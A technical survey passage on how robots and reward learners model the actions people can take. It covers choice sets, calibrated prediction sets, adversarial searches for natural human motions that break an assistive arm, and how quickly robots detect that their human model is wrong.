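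Even when the options are explicit, the person may not see what distinguishes them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies comparisons between pairs of answers from language models, where the choice set is known. Raters may split evenly when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading, because few of them have time to find the flaw. Under the standard model, an even split implies that the two answers are about equally good.

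In Xing's model, the reward gap is multiplied by how much attention raters give it, so the labels alone can't distinguish a small gap from a large one that people miss. Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In one example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most raters get every comparison right. But they notice the difference between B and C ten times as readily as the difference between A and C, so B beats C by a wide margin, A beats C narrowly, and the standard model ranks B above A. More labels don't fix this, because the labels already show accurately what raters choose.

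### Demonstrators with limited controls

More recent methods try to avoid guessing the choice set. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) consider people who know how to do a task but have poor controls, such as a joystick that moves a robot arm along one axis at a time. Their method allows the person's available actions to be an unknown subset of the robot's.

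The robot ignores which actions the person took and learns how close each situation is to the end of the task. Situations near the end of a demonstration score close to 1, and earlier ones score lower. The robot then practises and earns a reward whenever its score goes up. In situations that no demonstration covered, it fills in scores along its own path between points where its estimates are reliable. This lets it find shortcuts that the person could not take.

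In a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, and reached the goal by going along two edges. The robot could also move diagonally, and only the new method found the diagonal route. On a real robot arm, copying the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, and the new method took 12 seconds.

The method assumes, in place of a choice set, that the task has a clear goal and that the demonstrator reaches it. It therefore doesn't help the person who can't carry the coffee without spilling it. It also treats slowness as a limitation, so it wouldn't distinguish someone who carries a full cup slowly on purpose from someone with a slow joystick.

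Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, use a set of actions that the person may have *meant* to take, which contains everything within a chosen radius of each demonstrated action. The robot looks for a policy that stays within these regions and acts confidently and consistently. It copies every mistake if the radius is zero, but if the radius is very large, any consistent behaviour fits, including a very simple policy that ignores the task. Intermediate radii worked best, and they recommend 0.2 for experts and up to 0.5 for novices, after scaling all actions to a sphere of radius 1. Robots trained this way learned better from 20 human demonstrators than robots that copied the actions or disregarded the poor ones, though training took about five times as long as plain copying.

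*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, which is to train a model on examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known. The model learns which rewards go with which behaviour, so nobody has to specify what the person could have done. With enough examples, it does as well as any method could. But the people it is later used on have to behave like the people in the examples. If nobody in the examples had a hand tremor, the model has no basis for interpreting a user who has one.

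### One set or two

A designer can sometimes use the same set as both the choice set and the admissible set. When people compare two answers on a screen, both answers belong in each set, and the guarantee can come from a limit on the share of wrong choices. In an open space, a walker can take any heading, so a robot can use one list of headings both to learn where people are going and to avoid hitting them.

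A worst-case bound on the time to learn always needs separate admissible and choice sets, because for a Bayesian learner the admissible set must exclude at least one option in the choice set. The designer also needs separate sets when people's abilities are uncertain, because caution then means admitting more actions but assuming that fewer options were available to the person. For example, the user of an assistive arm can push the joystick any way at any moment, so a safety analysis should admit every input. But the learner shouldn't assume the user could have combined those inputs into a smooth, level motion.

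The two sets still affect each other, because the likelihood threshold uses probabilities that depend on the choice set. In the example with actions a, m and b, a threshold of 0.2 admitted a and m for a person with goal A, and gave a bound of 13 steps. If the person cannot take action a, the probabilities of m and b in the noisily rational model rescale from 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.75 and 0.25. Action b then passes the threshold, and there is no longer a bound.

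If the learner wrongly assumes that all three actions were available, this person's behaviour lowers the log-odds of goal A by an average of 0.33 per step, so the learner gradually becomes sure of goal B. If it knows that only m and b were available, the same behaviour raises the log-odds of goal A by an average of 0.48 per step.

An engineer who isn't sure what people can do could apply the threshold under each plausible choice set and admit every action that passes under at least one of them. In this example, if the engineer thinks some people may be unable to take action a, this rule admits all three actions, and there is no longer a bound on the time to learn goal A.

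## Whether real people stay inside the assumed set

None of the likelihood thresholds in the studies above came from measurements of how people behave. Some researchers instead build the set from recordings of what people did, which gives some evidence of how often people act outside it.

### Sets built from recordings

Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, recorded 1,000 lane changes by ten people in simulated traffic. They split the recordings into lane keeping and lane changing, lined up the starting points, and looked for the narrowest band that contained a chosen share of the paths. They call this band an empirical reachable set. They then checked how many new paths stayed inside it from start to finish.

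| Share of recorded paths the band contains | New lane-keeping paths inside | New lane-changing paths inside |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 90% | 72% | 68% |
| 80% | 63% | 66% |
| 50% | 31% | 48% |

A band built to contain 90% of paths therefore missed about 30% of new ones. This is probably partly because the method searches for the narrowest band, which fits it tightly to the available recordings. As Driggs-Campbell and colleagues point out, the method also tends to discard paths with extreme steering first. These are the paths a neighbouring car most needs to be ready for.

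Even when the band contained every recorded lane change, 16% of new lane changes left it, although the band was only 11% smaller than the region a car could reach at constant speed.

*Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (Shih, 2019) learned limits on people's inputs instead of their paths. Eight people each used three keys, for turn rates of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, to steer a simulated vehicle through 50 encounters with a robot vehicle that never gave way. A model trained to predict which key each person would press was right about 78% of the time. Shih took the model's most likely keys for the next two seconds, widened that range of turn rates by a fixed amount, and computed where the vehicle could go.

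In one example, widening the range by 0.2 gave a set that contained 75.2% of the participants' paths. Widening it by 0.45 raised this only to 77.5%, while allowing the full range of turn rates raised it to 100%. The jump is probably because participants could choose only three turn rates, one per key, spaced 0.5 apart. When the model settles on one key, a range widened by 0.45 still leaves out the other two.

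### What calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction avoids the first problem by choosing the cut-off on recordings that played no part in fitting the model.

The promised coverage for people like those in the recordings is an average over all the calibration datasets an engineer might have collected. Binny and Dixit use a stricter version that applies to the one dataset the engineer actually has. By their formula, with a 90% target and 1,000 recordings, the actual coverage is at least about 88% for all but the unluckiest 1% of datasets. With 250 recordings, it is at least about 85%.

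The guarantee also holds only on average over people. If one pedestrian in ten uses an electric wheelchair, a 90% set could contain the actions of every walker and those of no wheelchair user. The guarantee does not limit how far outside the set the remaining 10% may go.

The coverage can also apply to a single moment rather than a whole encounter. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) give each robot action a safety score that must not fall below zero. The score depends on what the person does next, so the robot must compute it from a forecast. They measured the errors in these scores in simulation and made the robot keep an extra margin to allow for them. A small neural network adjusts the margin to the situation.

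The table shows the results for a robot crossing a simulated crowd, averaged over 500 runs.

| Safety margin | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

Gonzales and colleagues aimed for a 99% probability of safety at each step. They acknowledge that the robot fell slightly short, which they attribute to errors in the network that sets the margin. Even at exactly 99%, the chance of staying safe through all 80 steps of their test with a single person would be only 45% if failures at different steps were independent.

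Their guarantee also includes a term for how much the conditions of use differ from the calibration conditions. They say this term is hard to compute in practice. It might be large here, because the crowd model came from recordings of pedestrians with no robot among them.

### When people react to the machine

When people react to a change in the robot's margin, the old calibration can leave the margin too large or too small. Binny and Dixit simulated agents that steer around one another and calibrated the robot's margin once. With two agents, the regions meant to contain the other agent's positions were allowed to miss 15% of them but missed only 0.30%. The robot was so cautious that it reached its goal without a collision in only 90.5% of runs, compared with at least 96.5% for methods that calibrated repeatedly. With three agents, all using margins calibrated once, the regions were allowed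 to miss 10% of positions but missed 40.4%.

Four rounds of calibration reduced misses with three agents to 11.03%, or to 7.10% when the robot also retrained its predictor each round. However, when the version without retraining ran for more rounds, the margins started to change again. The proof that the margins settle assumes that each change in the margin leads to a smaller one in the next round.

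Recalibration alone gives little protection until the margins settle. In the pedestrian simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car that only recalibrated had almost no coverage in the early rounds, though coverage recovered later. They fix this by widening the region before each change of plan, which provably keeps the coverage in every round.

The proof requires a starting margin that is already safe, which in practice means a very wide one, and enough observations under each plan. The pedestrian simulation used 1,000 runs per round. The proof that the margin converges also requires people to react weakly. If the margin changes by one metre, the resulting change of plan may shift anyone's path by at most 33 centimetres. The drone simulation assumed a limit of 60 centimetres, so the convergence proof did not cover it, although the margin still settled.

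Both teams tested simulated agents, so the size of the effect with real people is uncertain. It should be smallest where the machine changes little from one version to the next.

### Searching for motions that break a robot

Recordings show how often people leave the assumed set but not what happens when they do. Leaving the set may be harmless, and a dangerous motion may be well inside it. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) looked for the motions that do the most damage at each level of naturalness, which avoided having to decide in advance how unnatural a motion could be.

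Their robot arm is mounted on a seat and scratches an itch on the arm of the person sitting there. Only the person knows where the itch is. The robot had learned to help one simulated person and succeeded almost every time. A second simulated person then learned to make the robot's reward R as low as possible, without straying too far from the first:

minimise R(robot, new person), subject to D(new person, original person) ≤ limit

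D is a divergence, a measure of how much two patterns of behaviour differ. He et al. use the chi-squared divergence. Its standard form squares the difference between the two probabilities of each action, divides by the original probability, and adds up the results.

A limit on divergence and a likelihood threshold admit different people. In the three-action example, people with goal A take a, m and b 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Someone who takes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.12 from that pattern, while someone who always takes m has a divergence of 2.33. A limit of 0.5 would admit only the first person. The threshold of 0.2 admitted only the second, because it ruled out b entirely but allowed m at every step.

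The robot's world is too complicated to compute D directly, so a neural network learns to judge naturalness. It trains on 40 recordings of the original simulated person, ten minutes in all, and learns to distinguish them from the new person's motions. Meanwhile the new person learns to satisfy

maximise −R(robot, new person) − λ × D(new person, original person)

At λ = 0, the new simulated person only tries to make the robot fail. At a very large λ, they behave like the original person. He et al. trained 54 such simulated people for each robot, using different values of λ and adding more values where naturalness changed most abruptly. They plotted the judge's naturalness score for each person against how badly the robot did, then joined the outermost points to form a curve they call the natural-adversarial frontier. A smaller area under the curve means a more robust robot.

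Many failures occurred at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, where a score of 1 means the judge always takes the motion for the original person's. In some of these failures, the robot hit the person's head. The table compares four ways of training the robot.

| How the robot was trained | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| With one simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
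| PALM, which learns to recognise different kinds of people | 0.668 | 95% |
| With one person, then with failures from the search | 0.473 | 100% |

He et al. write that the existing robust methods improve on ordinary training, but in their own results PALM did worse than ordinary training. The last method did best, perhaps partly because its training included the kind of failure that the search looks for.

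They also tested two of the robots with real people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used the robot normally, and one author tried to make it collide. All their motions fell inside the frontier, meaning the search had found equally natural motions with worse results. The author found the robot with the larger area easier to break, because just stretching out an arm sent it into an unstable spin. Fifteen other people compared motions from the search with users' motions that had similar scores, and saw little difference in how natural they looked.

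The newcomers had first watched three examples of the simulated person and been asked to move in a similar way. The study therefore shows that the search finds failures that users don't come across, but it doesn't show how far people stray without a demonstration. "Natural" here also means close to the simulated person's behavior.

The frontier estimates the worst case but does not bound it. When He and colleagues repeated the search with a different measure of naturalness, they found some failures that the first search had missed. The judge also evaluates each moment separately, so it can accept a sequence of ordinary postures that nobody would produce in that order. The likelihood threshold has the same weakness.

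### Estimating how well the model fits

A robot can also check, while it is running, whether its model explains the behavior of the person in front of it. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating the rationality parameter β as the robot's confidence in its model, not as a fixed fact about people. When someone acts in a way that has low probability under the model, the estimate of β falls and the forecast spreads out.

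A robot that estimated β and two that kept it fixed did about equally well when the model explained the person's motion. When the person had a goal or avoided an obstacle that the robots did not know about, the robot that estimated β was safer and more efficient.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) gives the update rule for a person whose actions form a bell curve around the predicted one. Lower values of β make the curve wider. Suppose the robot starts with equal probability on β = 1 and on β = 0.04, which makes the curve five times as wide. An action one standard deviation of the narrower curve from the prediction raises the probability of β = 1 from 50% to 76%. An action three standard deviations away is 15 times as likely under the wider curve, so it would instead lower that probability from 50% to 6%.

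A long spell of ordinary behaviour can make such a robot slow to notice a change. If its belief in the wider curve has dropped to 0.1%, the same surprising action raises it only to 1.5%. The 2022 method therefore mixes a little of the starting belief back in before each update. With a 10% share, the same action raises the belief to about 45%. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed up the inference.

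### How quickly a robot could notice

The bookshop analysis by Bajcsy and colleagues gives a limit on how fast this can work. The robot considered two values of β, 1 and 0, and observed the pedestrian every 0.45 seconds. Its model assumed the pedestrian was heading for the door, and it counted that model as wrong once the probability it gave to β = 0 reached 90%.

When every action was allowed and the prior was even, the fastest possible detection took 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, across 1,010 starting positions. Bajcsy and colleagues then tested eight priors from 121 starting positions and found that detection took longer when the robot began with more confidence in its model.

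Suppose the most revealing step available multiplies the odds that the robot's model is wrong by four. If the robot starts at even odds, it takes two steps, or 0.9 seconds, to reach odds of 9 to 1, which is a 90% belief that the model is wrong. If it starts with a 10% belief, it takes four steps, or 1.8 seconds. At 1% it takes five, or 2.3 seconds.

These times are only lower bounds on the robot's reaction time, because a pedestrian who is going elsewhere may still start by walking towards the door. However good its learning algorithm is, a robot that relies on detecting a wrong forecast must be able to stay safe for at least 0.9 to 2.72 seconds while the forecast is wrong. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the pedestrian covers 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time.

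### Treating an impossible action as an alarm

The robot can also watch for actions that its assumptions rule out. If someone does something that no listed goal allows, the guarantee no longer applies, and the robot can switch to a policy that doesn't depend on knowing the goal, such as stopping. Freedman, Shah and Dragan assumed such a fallback when they left these cases out of their study of choice sets.

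This alarm misses many departures because the robot doesn't know which goal's set to check. In the three-action example with a threshold of 0.2, a person with goal A may take a or m, and a person with goal B may take m or b. If someone with goal A takes b, they have left their own set, but b is allowed for goal B. Since each of the three actions is allowed for at least one goal, no single action can raise the alarm.

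Checking the whole history works better. Neither goal allows both a and b, so the alarm can go off once the robot has seen both. But people who follow the model for goal A exactly take b one time in ten, so the alarm would go off within 13 steps for three in four of them.

An alarm also comes only after the person has acted. In the road simulations by Hu and colleagues, the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the adversary was free to break the assumption, even though the robot updated its belief after surprising behaviour. The fallback therefore has to be safe from wherever the robot is when the alarm goes off, and the robot has to check this before each step, as SARA shield does.

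Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and can stop in half a second, and a person may walk straight at it at 0.6 metres per second. If the robot brakes only after detecting that its model is wrong, it needs a starting gap of 2.0 to 4.9 metres, even with the fastest detection times from the bookshop. A robot that checks at every step whether it could still stop in time needs only 0.55 metres.
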